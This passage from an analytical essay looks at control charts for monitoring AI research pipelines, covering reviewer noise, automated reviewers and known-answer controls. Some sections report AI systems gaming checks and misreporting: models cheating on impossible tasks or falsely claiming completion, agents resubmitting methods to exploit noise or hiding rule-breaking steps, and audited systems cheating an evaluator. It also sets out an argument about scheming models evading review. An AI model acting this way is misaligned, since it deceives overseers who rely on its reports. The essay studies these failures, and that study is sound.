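| Hard | 0.45 | +0.262 | −0.282 |

A flag on an easy topic counts more against the system because it is more surprising, and a clean paper on a hard topic counts more in its favour.

An adjusted chart needs a normal rate of flawed papers for each topic, and FARS's 140 reviewed papers are far too few to estimate those rates. Adjusting for topic can also hide a fault in the process. This is usually not a problem in hospitals, where surgeons mostly treat the patients who arrive, but FARS picks its topics, so the choice of topic is part of the process. If the system drifted towards topics it handled badly, the share of flawed papers would rise without the adjusted chart signalling a change, so an operator would need an unadjusted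 chart as well.

### Papers that build on earlier papers

Research systems can also learn from their own output, or pick up errors from it. The AI Scientist, for example, builds an archive of research ideas, so a later idea can depend on earlier ones. Tang and colleagues describe FARS projects as able to run independently of one another, which limits how much one project can affect the next. But FARS's agents search open-access papers and public code before they write a proposal, and the developers published the system's own papers and code online. A later project could therefore find an earlier paper and cite a mistaken result from it. There is no evidence that this happened during the 17-day run, but it would become more likely the longer such a system ran.

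Feedback of this kind makes neighbouring papers resemble each other, which causes too many false alarms on a chart of single values. Suppose each score keeps, on average, half of the previous score's distance from the mean, so that neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5. Successive scores then differ by less than independent ones would. The standard deviation estimated from those differences, using the moving range, is only 71 per cent of its true value (√(1 − 0.5) = 0.71). The control limits are therefore 2.1 true standard deviations from the centre line instead of three. For normally distributed scores, about one point in 29 would fall outside them by chance, instead of one in 370.

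If each score keeps only part of the previous score's deviation, the process is still stable, in the sense that its scores keep returning to the same mean. If each score kept all of that deviation, errors would accumulate without limit and the scores would have no fixed mean. A baseline from the first hundred papers would then be of little use for judging the thousandth.

In milder cases, analysts usually model the dependence and chart the residuals, which are the differences between each value and the model's prediction. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise using one part of the baseline to fit the model and the other to set the limits, so the method needs more data. It also weakens some signals. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift appears at full size in the first residual but at half size in every later one, because the model then predicts part of it.

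The operator of a software pipeline has a more direct solution, which is to start every project from the same saved state and block access to the system's earlier papers. The system then cannot build on its own good results, and building on earlier results is a large part of how research makes progress.

### Errors that papers share

Papers can resemble each other even when none influences the next. All FARS projects use the same base software, which the agents cannot modify. The projects also share stored datasets and models, a single gateway to outside language models, and a library of reference files with code examples. A wrong example in that library could put the same mistake into every paper whose agent looked it up.

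If the mistake is there from the first paper to the last, it raises the centre line and the chart will never reveal it. If shared faults come and go, papers written around the same time will tend to be flawed together. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two papers in a group of *n*. The variance of the group's average is then larger than the control limits assume, by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

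With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 2.9 times the assumed variance. The true standard deviation is therefore about 1.7 times the assumed one, so the upper limit is only 1.76 true standard deviations above the centre line. For a normal distribution, the chance of a false alarm above that limit rises from about 0.1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The flag chart does slightly worse, because it counts whole papers and its distribution is skewed. Under the beta-binomial, a common model for correlated counts, the chance that a group contains twelve or more flagged papers rises from 0.26 per cent to about 6 per cent. That is one false alarm every 17 groups, or 340 papers. The chart takes about 350 papers to detect a real rise to 0.40, so the operator would learn very little from a signal.

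A correlation of 0.1 means that the underlying flag rate varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Bursts of hard topics or a two-day fault in the gateway might produce that much variation, but a well-run pipeline might have far less. With a correlation of 0.02, the normal calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent, still four times the intended rate. The totals that Tang and colleagues report are not enough to determine which correlation is closer to the truth for FARS.

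One of the operator's two options is to treat the shared faults as special causes, in which case these alarms are not false. A chart should catch a broken gateway that spoils a dozen papers, and grouping papers by when they were produced makes such a fault easier to see.

The other option is to accept the extra variation as normal and set the limits using the differences between groups instead of the binomial formula. Donald Wheeler, a writer on quality control, recommends this for proportions. Zwetsloot and colleagues agree that it works well if the variation between groups comes only from common causes and sampling error. With a correlation of 0.1, the wider limits would raise the threshold for a signal from twelve flagged papers out of twenty to sixteen. False alarms would again be rare, at about one in 200 groups, but the chart would need about 760 papers to detect a rise to 0.40, which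 is more than FARS would write in eleven weeks.

### The argument over software

Programmers and their managers have already argued about whether control charts suit intellectual work. The disagreement mattered in practice because the Capability Maturity Model, a widely used rating scheme, required statistical process control for its two highest levels.

*Point/Counterpoint* (Weller, Card and colleagues, 2008), in the magazine *IEEE Software*, presents both sides of the debate over using control charts in software development. Ed Weller and David Card defended the charts as one useful tool among several when applied to key parts of development under the right conditions. Bob Raczynski and Bill Curtis answered that software data violate the method's assumptions. Programming tasks mix different levels of skill, complexity and project conditions, which in their view severely weakens a control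 chart.

Raczynski, in *Is Statistical Process Control Applicable to Software Development Processes?*, gives the example of a machine that makes screws. If workers alternate between feeding it iron and brass, the metals behave differently, and a single chart for both has wider limits than either would need alone. Suppose the two averages are two standard deviations apart and the metals arrive in random order and equal numbers. The overall standard deviation is then 1.4 times that of each metal, so a fault that would shift one metal's chart by one standard deviation shifts the combined chart by only 0.7 of its own. Separate charts would solve the problem in a screw factory. In software, Raczynski argues, there are so many "metals" that each chart would have too few points, and FARS's 67 topics have the same problem.

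He also doubts that engineers can compare one piece of code with another. He prints two short programs that each have 31 logical lines and score the same on a standard measure of complexity. One asks for two numbers and adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides them. The other is so obscure that an experienced programmer would need a while to work out what it does, and it has more chances for error. Similarly, a research paper with thirty experiments can go wrong in more ways than a paper with three, so a rise in flags may only mean that the papers have become more ambitious.

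One of his objections is weaker for AI systems. When a chart of human work signals, the cause may be poor sleep or a divorce, which a manager cannot remove the way a mechanic replaces a worn roller. An AI pipeline has no such personal causes, and its operators can keep complete logs, restore an earlier configuration and run the same task again. They may still not learn why a model made a particular error, but they can test whether undoing a change removes the error.

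The record of statistical process control in software is mixed. In *Practical applications of statistical process control*, Weller (2000) used it on inspection and test data from a major software release to judge quality during testing and predict quality after shipment, and concluded that the benefits can exceed the costs. Raczynski expected to find hundreds of published successes after more than a decade of official encouragement, but found only a few examples, which in general did not find and remove special causes. *Measures Suitable for SPC*, a later literature review, also notes that real attempts in software organisations ran into many problems. The more modest position of Weller and Card seems the better guide. It would favour charting a step that a research pipeline repeats in much the same form every time, such as checking references, over charting the merit of whole papers.

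### Using a chart to test for stability

An analyst can use a control chart on a process that may not be stable, because stability is the hypothesis under test during the baseline period. The analyst calculates what the points would look like if only common causes were at work and checks whether the actual points look that way. The assumption of stability matters later, in ongoing monitoring, when the limits are fixed and the user wants to predict how often false alarms will occur. Zwetsloot and colleagues observe that processes are typically unstable during the baseline period, often in unpredictable ways, and that most learning about a process happens then. Shewhart's own books dealt mainly with this baseline use of the chart.

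The test depends on the order of the points. Deming pointed out that swapping any two observations leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged, so a summary such as "27.9 per cent flagged" would be the same whether the flawed papers were scattered through the run or all came in the last week. He preferred a plain plot in order of production, which shows when each observation occurred.

Provost gives the example of a manager at an American health plan who charted how long patients waited for an appointment at the plan's clinics. Waiting times had been stable for the twelve months to August, but in September the chart showed a special cause. When she split the data by region, the whole increase came from the Northeast, where the plan was short of doctors. Temporary assignments and more recruitment stabilised waiting times again.

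A signal in the baseline is stronger evidence of instability than the lack of one is of stability. With 160 papers, about as many as FARS wrote, the chart would have eight groups of twenty. If the process were stable, with independent papers and a flag rate of 0.279, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that any group contained the twelve or more flagged papers needed for a signal. A signal would therefore be good reason to doubt at least one of those assumptions. If the true rate were instead 0.20 for the first 80 papers and 0.36 for the rest, the process would be badly unstable, but the chart would signal only about one time in ten. A direct comparison of the two halves at the 5 per cent significance level would detect the change about six times in ten, but only if the analyst had planned to split the series at the right place.

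An operator can improve these odds before the run begins by holding the model and prompts fixed, assigning topics in random order, and recording every change to the shared tools. Any signal would then have fewer possible explanations, and the operator could split the papers by topic or tool, as the manager split her clinics by region.

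## Whether the quality of a research result can be measured

A chart can signal because the reviewers have changed rather than the papers, even if an operator fixes the model, randomises the topics and logs every change to the tools. Factory gauges also drift, but an engineer can check a gauge against a steel block of known length. There is no equivalent reference for a paper's latent quality, which is its real worth to the people who use it.

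### Three properties in one score

Latent quality combines three properties, and a result can have some without the others. A result is correct if its claim is true. The method is sound if a false claim would probably have failed the test. The result has value if people gain something by knowing it. For example, a sloppy experiment can reach a true conclusion, and chance will occasionally lead a careful experiment to support a false one.

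Correct work can also add nothing new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing research that the keeper of the problem list had missed. The model was useful as a search tool but had discovered no new mathematics.

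Besides the overall rating, the FARS reviewers gave scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, contribution and presentation. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rating correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74), then soundness (0.65) and presentation (0.45). So the rating tracks value somewhat more closely than soundness, and it also rises with the quality of the writing, which is not part of latent quality. The correlations may overstate these links, since a reviewer who likes a paper may give it higher scores on everything.

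A chart of overall ratings could therefore stay flat while the papers became more interesting and less sound. Charting the separate scores would avoid this without any extra reviewing, though three charts give more false alarms than one. None of the scores directly measures whether the result is true.

### Proofs and predictions

How well anyone can measure correctness depends on the kind of claim. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks ways of verifying research and puts formal checkers like Lean at the top. Executable tests and physical experiments come next, and human judgement and a model's own opinion are in the lowest band.

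OpenAI's recent mathematics shows how much difference a formal check makes. Its model formalised every argument in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) in Lean. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error that also affected the other two. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

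Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worried about the proofs without a Lean check, which were more than half of the total. He expected some of those to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

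After a formal check, someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) lists this step among the unfinished parts of the review of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth having. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

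Another weakness of the October release as control chart data is that its results were selected. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If every published proof had to pass Lean first, the share that passed would always be 100 per cent, and the chart would show no variation. The share of attempted problems that ended in a checked proof would be an excellent quality characteristic, but plotting it requires the failures in the order they occurred. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too, for the sake of open science.

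Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, is at the opposite extreme. Its most important claims concern how a future model will behave, including in situations where misbehaviour would be dangerous. Nobody can safely test such a claim by putting the model in those situations, so researchers study weaker models or use artificial tests, then judge how far the results carry over. That judgement can be wrong even when the experiment is sound.

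Most FARS papers fall between the two. A reviewer with the code and logs can check whether an experiment produced the number in the paper, but must use judgement to decide whether that number supports the paper's conclusion.

### Reviewers as measuring instruments

Giving the same paper to two reviewers shows how much error there is in reviewing, just as measuring the same shaft twice does for a gauge. Among the 95 FARS papers with at least two reviews, reviewers gave identical ratings to 28.4 per cent. The highest and lowest ratings were one level (two points) apart for another 47.4 per cent, two levels apart for 20.0 per cent, and three levels apart (a 0 and a 6) for 4.2 per cent. The average gap was 2.00 points.

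The reviewers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Although the scale ran from 0 to 10, about three-quarters of the ratings were a 2 or a 4, which makes the agreement look stronger than it was. If the reviewers had drawn their ratings at random from this mix, they would still have agreed completely on about 22 per cent of the papers, and the average gap would have been about 2.35 points.

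Conference reviewing is also noisy. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two independent committees review the same submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the process is highly noisy and subjective. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, the committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23 per cent of the papers. A similar experiment in 2014 found 25.9 per cent disagreement, a figure that *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses to calibrate its own estimates. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5 per cent.

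The correlation of 0.58 is useful because it estimates the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between papers. Suppose each committee's score is the paper's latent quality *T* plus an error, with the two errors unrelated and equally variable:

X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂

The only thing the scores share is *T*, so their covariance is the variance of *T*. Dividing by the variance of a score gives the correlation,

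Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

which is the reliability. *T* here is whatever the two committees both respond to, so if both prefer fluent writing, fluency counts as quality in this calculation.

The FARS gaps also give a rough estimate of the reliability of a single rating. The average gap is 85 per cent of what random ratings would give, so disagreement between reviewers accounts for about 72 per cent of the variance (0.85 squared), which leaves a reliability of roughly 0.3. With only 95 papers, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5.

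A reliability of 0.3 does not mean that the FARS reviewers were worse than those at NeurIPS, because the figure of 0.58 is for averages of several reviews. Averaging *m* reviews, each with reliability *r*, gives a reliability of

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three has a reliability of 0.56. The same reviewers are less reliable when the papers differ less in quality, and papers from a single pipeline may resemble each other more than a conference's submissions do.

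### How noise slows a chart

Measurement error makes the observed scores vary more than latent quality does. If latent quality has standard deviation σ and the scores have reliability r, the scores have standard deviation σ/√r. A shift of *d* standard deviations in latent quality therefore appears on the chart as a shift of only d√r standard deviations. At a reliability of 0.58, a shift of one standard deviation appears as a shift of 0.76.

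| Reliability | Apparent size of a one-sigma shift | Shewhart chart, average points to signal | CUSUM (k = ½, h = 5), average points to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no measurement error) | 1.00 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.58 | 0.76 | 79 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 137 | 32 |

With one review per paper, a Shewhart chart would need 137 papers, most of FARS's run, to detect the shift. Reviewers' errors don't change the false alarm rate, because the analyst calculates the control limits from the variation in the scores, which already includes those errors.

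With more reviews per paper, the CUSUM signals after fewer papers, but this may be a poor use of reviewers. It signals after about 17 papers (51 reviews) with three reviews per paper, and after 32 papers (32 reviews) with one. An operator with plenty of papers and few reviewers should therefore use one review per paper to monitor the process, although anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular paper would want all three.

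The integrity flags appear to be even noisier than the ratings. FARS reviewers recorded a formal violation in 47 of the 282 reviews. These flags covered 39 papers, so more than one reviewer flagged at most eight papers. The count of 39 is much closer to the roughly 42 papers expected if flags were assigned to reviews at random than to the roughly 23 expected if all reviewers of a paper always agreed.

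Part of the problem is deciding what counts as a violation. Reviewers raised a formal flag in 16.7 per cent of reviews, but a language model that Tang and colleagues used to classify the text found that 44.0 per cent described at least one of the eight kinds of integrity failure. Reviewers nearly always raised a flag when they mentioned invented methods or baselines (20 of 22 reviews), but did so in only 22 of the 64 reviews that mentioned serious faults in experimental design, such as confounded comparisons or suppressed results. If they had also raised a flag in the other 42, the rate for the same papers would have been 31.6 per cent.

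These figures cover only failures that a reviewer noticed and wrote about, so they don't show how many went unnoticed. The lack of overlap between reviewers suggests that some did. Tang and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the figures that reviewers reliably catch the gravest failures.

### Automated reviewers

A language model could review every paper as soon as it appeared, which would remove the shortage of reviewers. Tang and colleagues also had an automated system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, score 165 of the FARS papers. Its scores averaged 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers.

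The difference of 1.77 points is not in itself a problem for a control chart, since it would only raise the centre line. The spread of the scores is more worrying. The automated reviewer's average was higher, yet it gave only 1.8 per cent of papers a score of 6 or more, compared with 11.4 per cent for the human reviewers (a figure that single reviews probably inflate). This suggests that the automated scores bunch closely around 5. If that is because the program barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones, its scores may also barely change when the papers get worse.

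Direct comparisons of human and automated scores are still small. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) had six research systems write papers on the subjects of eight award-winning conference papers. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the manuscripts, and human experts then reviewed those ten. The human and automated scores correlated at 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for contribution, but only 0.29 for the overall rating. With ten papers, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.29 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the study leaves open how closely the overall ratings agree.

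The experts also reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 per cent of their evaluations, although all of these papers had passed automated review. The research systems mostly ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so systems built on newer models may fabricate less. Even so, automated reviewers that give very similar scores each time can all miss the same problem.

### Constant bias and drifting judges

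The noise calculations assume that reviewers' errors are unrelated and average to zero. Errors that all go in the same direction are bias, and adding reviewers who share the bias does not reduce it. A constant bias, like a mistake present in every paper, moves the centre line and both control limits together, so it never shows up on the chart.

Suppose that 40 per cent of a system's papers have a serious flaw, and that reviewers catch 70 per cent of the flawed papers and never flag a clean one. They would flag 28 per cent of all papers, about the FARS rate, and miss the flaws in another 12 per cent. The chart would stay within its limits as long as these rates held. The next two rows show what happens if the reviewers change.

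| | Papers with a serious flaw | Flawed papers caught | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Papers get worse, reviewers catch less | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| Papers stay the same, reviewers catch everything | 40% | 100% | 40% |

In the second row, the papers have become much worse, but the chart cannot signal it because the flag rate has not changed. This might happen if a newer model wrote more plausible papers. In the third row, better reviewing raises the flag rate to 40 per cent, the same rate as after the faulty model update in the proportion chart example. The operator would then look for a fault in a pipeline that had not changed.

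The judge can change as volunteers get tired or learn what to look for, or when a company updates the model behind an automated reviewer. Changes in language models can also affect human reviews, since reviewers reported using such models in 74.5 per cent of the FARS reviews, mostly to polish or summarise. An operator could watch for drift by periodically mixing the same few old papers into the stream and charting their scores. Because the papers stay the same, a shift in their scores would mean the judge had changed. This check cannot reveal a constant bias, which can be detected only with papers whose faults are already known.

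### The case for expecting hidden errors

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that bias of this kind will be a serious problem when AI systems do alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. They assume that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work. Their argument has four main premises:

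1. The plan needs a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective.
2. Producing the estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on that judgement will make errors that human reviewers tend not to notice.
4. Experience cannot safely correct these errors, because they may come to light only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

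If all four hold, the research could survive extensive checking and strongly indicate that a model is safe when it is not.

The second premise rests on two tasks in particular. One is deciding what a test on today's models implies about a future model, since alignment cannot be measured directly. The other is combining evidence from studies that may all be wrong for the same reason. Ten papers might each conclude that a model is safe, each with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least one in twenty. Even if every paper reported its own uncertainty honestly, a reader who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

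Bowkis and colleagues support the third premise with several reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share the same training may repeat each other's errors, and reviewers may rush because agents produce so much work. Later on, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

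This premise has the least direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models make serious errors and misreport their work, but they include only the cases that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They give reasons to expect that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in comparable human research, but they don't measure whether this is so, although it could be tested.

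The fourth premise separates alignment from most other science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Their error did little harm, but researchers who are wrong about whether a powerful AI system is safe might not get a second attempt.

The third premise matters most to someone running a control chart because it predicts a bias that grows as training makes the agents better at satisfying reviewers. Ratings could then rise while latent quality stayed the same or fell, and the chart would signal an improvement.

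### Alignment problems with a measurable target

Some alignment problems have clearer standards of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and chose these failures partly because they could measure success with fixed tests instead of open-ended human judgement.

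Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small language models and saw the scores. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting just one.

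For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A single proxy can evidently become unreliable once agents optimise for it, and using several different ones helped.

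The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each received one score, the highest would exceed their true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the measurement error on average.

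Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. One common form was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. The true rate may be higher, since some cheating may have gone undetected.

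The study is good evidence that automated alignment research can have a usable quality characteristic. An operator could chart each method's score on the hidden benchmark in order of production, provided the agents never saw those scores. But the study does not resolve Bowkis and colleagues' main concern. The benchmarks measured known failures, mostly in small models that people can still test safely. Whether the results would hold for a more capable future model remains a matter of judgement.

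Chen and colleagues imagine people choosing or building the benchmarks while agents search for methods that do well on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually propose the benchmarks too, and that any flaw in one would spread to all the research optimised for it.

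## Substitute measurements: artefact checks and studies with known answers

An operator who cannot plot a paper's worth can plot simpler things that people can check the day it appears, such as whether its citations lead to real publications and whether the numbers in its tables match the experiment's log. The operator can also give the system a question whose answer the checkers already know, or plant an error in a draft and see whether anyone finds it. None of these measures latent quality directly, so their usefulness depends on how closely they track it.

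### Comparing a paper with its own files

FARS left code, logs and results for every paper. Comparing a manuscript with such files takes less judgement than reviewing it. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers this way. Five systems wrote 15 papers each, making three attempts at each of five optimisation problems from computer engineering, such as cutting the cost of moving data across cloud networks. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their differences come mostly from how each one organises the work.

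The audit had four checks:

- The auditors re-ran each paper's code on the task's official evaluator and compared the result with the score in the paper. The two could differ by 1 per cent or by three standard deviations of the evaluator's own variation, whichever was larger.
- Language models read the code and voted on whether it broke the task's rules, for example by storing the answers to known test cases.
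- A program looked up every reference in scholarly databases.
- Language models compared the method section with the code and voted on whether the two described the same algorithm.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking rules | Invented references | Method matches code | Accepted by an automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
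| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because the score for one problem depends on the speed of the hardware.

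Many of the failures had causes that an engineer could fix. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote their references from the model's memory, while the two systems with no invented references took theirs from a database. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its papers in separate stages, and the writing agent gets no information about how the code works. One of its papers described a fast approximate cost model and a special encoding, neither of which was in the code. Four of AI Scientist-v2's seven mismatched scores arose because the writing stage took a flattering number from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79.

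Faults like these are part of a system's design, so they count as common causes. A control chart would signal only if something new went wrong, for example if the citation database went offline and the system started relying on the model's memory.

While drafting, ScientistOne also tags each sentence that contains a number with the line of the experiment log that the number came from. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 matched their log line to within 5 per cent. Most of the 12 mismatches were mistakes by the checking program, which, for instance, compared the "80GB" in a graphics processor's name with an unrelated line. Meng and colleagues found at most four real errors among them.

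The audit has several weaknesses. The same team built ScientistOne and designed the audit, and ScientistOne checks its own claims against their sources before it finishes a paper, so its good results are partly due to its design. The test conditions caused some of the other systems' failures. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing when the auditors ran them separately. AI Scientist-v2 needed so much rewriting to attempt these problems that Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of comparisons on rule-breaking and on method. The samples are also small, so even a perfect 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22 per cent.

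People confirmed every failure that the first three checks found, but nobody measured how many faults the checks missed.

### Research questions with known answers

Researchers can use health records to estimate the effects of thousands of treatments, but they face a similar problem with hidden errors because patients who receive different drugs also differ in ways the records don't fully capture. In *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) proposed running one standard procedure on many questions and measuring its error on questions with known answers.

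The researchers compared 17 treatments for depression on 22 outcomes, including stroke and nausea. Counting each pair of treatments in both directions gave 5,984 questions. They ran each question on four large insurance databases and dropped any comparison with fewer than 2,500 patients in a group, which left 17,718 estimates. Each estimate was a hazard ratio, the rate of the outcome under one treatment divided by the rate under the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

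The measurement of error, which they call calibration, had five steps:

1. They chose 52 negative controls, which are outcomes that none of the treatments should cause. One was ingrown nails. The true hazard ratio for a negative control is 1.
2. They made 156 positive controls, because real ones are scarce and the size of their effects is uncertain. For each negative control, they added simulated cases among patients on one treatment until the true ratio was 1.5, then 2, then 4.
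3. They ran the standard procedure on the controls exactly as on the real questions.
4. They compared the answers with the truth and estimated the distribution of the procedure's systematic error, which is the error that would remain even with unlimited patients.
5. They used this distribution to correct the estimates and confidence intervals for the real questions.

The correction works on the logarithm of the hazard ratio. In a simplified form, let *y* be the logarithm of an estimate and *s* its standard error, and let the systematic error have mean *m* and standard deviation *t*. The corrected 95 per cent interval is

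(y − m) ± 1.96 × √(s² + t²)

The full method also lets *m* and *t* vary with the size of the true effect.

Suppose a study finds a hazard ratio of 1.30 with a standard error of 0.10, which gives an interval from 1.07 to 1.58, so the treatment appears to be harmful. If the controls show a systematic error with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.12, the corrected ratio is 1.24, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.68. This interval includes 1, so the treatment may not be harmful.

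In a real example, the correction only slightly changed the hazard ratio for stroke with duloxetine compared with sertraline, from 1.13 (0.81 to 1.61) to 1.11 (0.77 to 1.62). On the controls for this pair of drugs, fewer than 95 per cent of the intervals contained the true value before correction, and close to 95 per cent did afterwards. Schuemie and colleagues also tested the method by leaving out each negative control and the positive controls made from it in turn, and calibrating on the rest.

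With calibration, the share of questions on which the four databases showed little disagreement beyond chance rose from 58 to 83 per cent. Part of this improvement is automatic, because calibration usually widens the intervals, and estimates with wide intervals disagree less often.

The results also matched four of five findings from clinical trials. The exception was bupropion. Trials found that it causes fewer sexual problems than similar drugs, but in three of the databases it appeared to cause more. In one, patients on bupropion had 1.43 times the rate of lost libido of patients on sertraline, with a calibrated interval from 1.09 to 1.89. Doctors may have been giving bupropion to patients who already had sexual problems. The controls could not correct for this because they were conditions, such as toenail problems, that doctors don't consider when choosing an antidepressant.

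An operator could mix questions with known answers into a stream of AI research in the same way. For a negative control, the operator might ask whether renaming the variables in a training program makes the trained model more accurate. Renaming cannot do this, but results vary from run to run, so a careless system might report an improvement. The operator could also hide an effect of known size in a dataset as a positive control. Both kinds are necessary, since a system that always reported "no effect" would pass every negative control.

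The share of wrong answers would make a good quality characteristic because measuring it requires no opinion about merit, but it would be expensive. At FARS's cost of about $1,120 a paper, 52 negative controls would cost $58,000, almost a third of what its whole run cost. If one paper in ten were a known-answer study, a run of 166 papers would include about 17. At a true error rate of 20 per cent, the estimate would then have a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

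### Planted errors

Known-answer studies test the system that does the research, and planted errors test the people or programs that check it. Planted errors could expose the case from the previous section, in which the papers got worse but the flag rate stayed at 28 per cent because the reviewers caught a smaller share of the flawed ones. Suppose the operator plants 20 flawed drafts in the stream and the reviewers flag 14, a catch rate of 70 per cent. If they never flag a clean paper, the true share of flawed papers is about 0.28/0.70, or 40 per cent. If they later flagged only 10 of another 20 planted drafts while the flag rate stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 56 per cent.

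With only twenty drafts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reviewers' catch rate runs from 46 to 88 per cent, so the share of flawed papers could be between 32 and 61 per cent. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. People can only plant errors they can think of, and these may be the easiest to catch. If the AI Security Institute's researchers are right that AI systems make errors people tend not to notice, planted errors will lead to an overestimate of the reviewers' catch rate.

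The ScientistOne audit included an accidental test of this kind. In one task, which involved rearranging a table of data, three systems independently cheated in the same way, by writing programs that moved values between columns. The official evaluator did not detect this because it counted only rows and characters. Five language-model judges also read each program. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's. The audit therefore recorded one violation instead of three, and ScientistOne's reported count of zero violations should be at least one.

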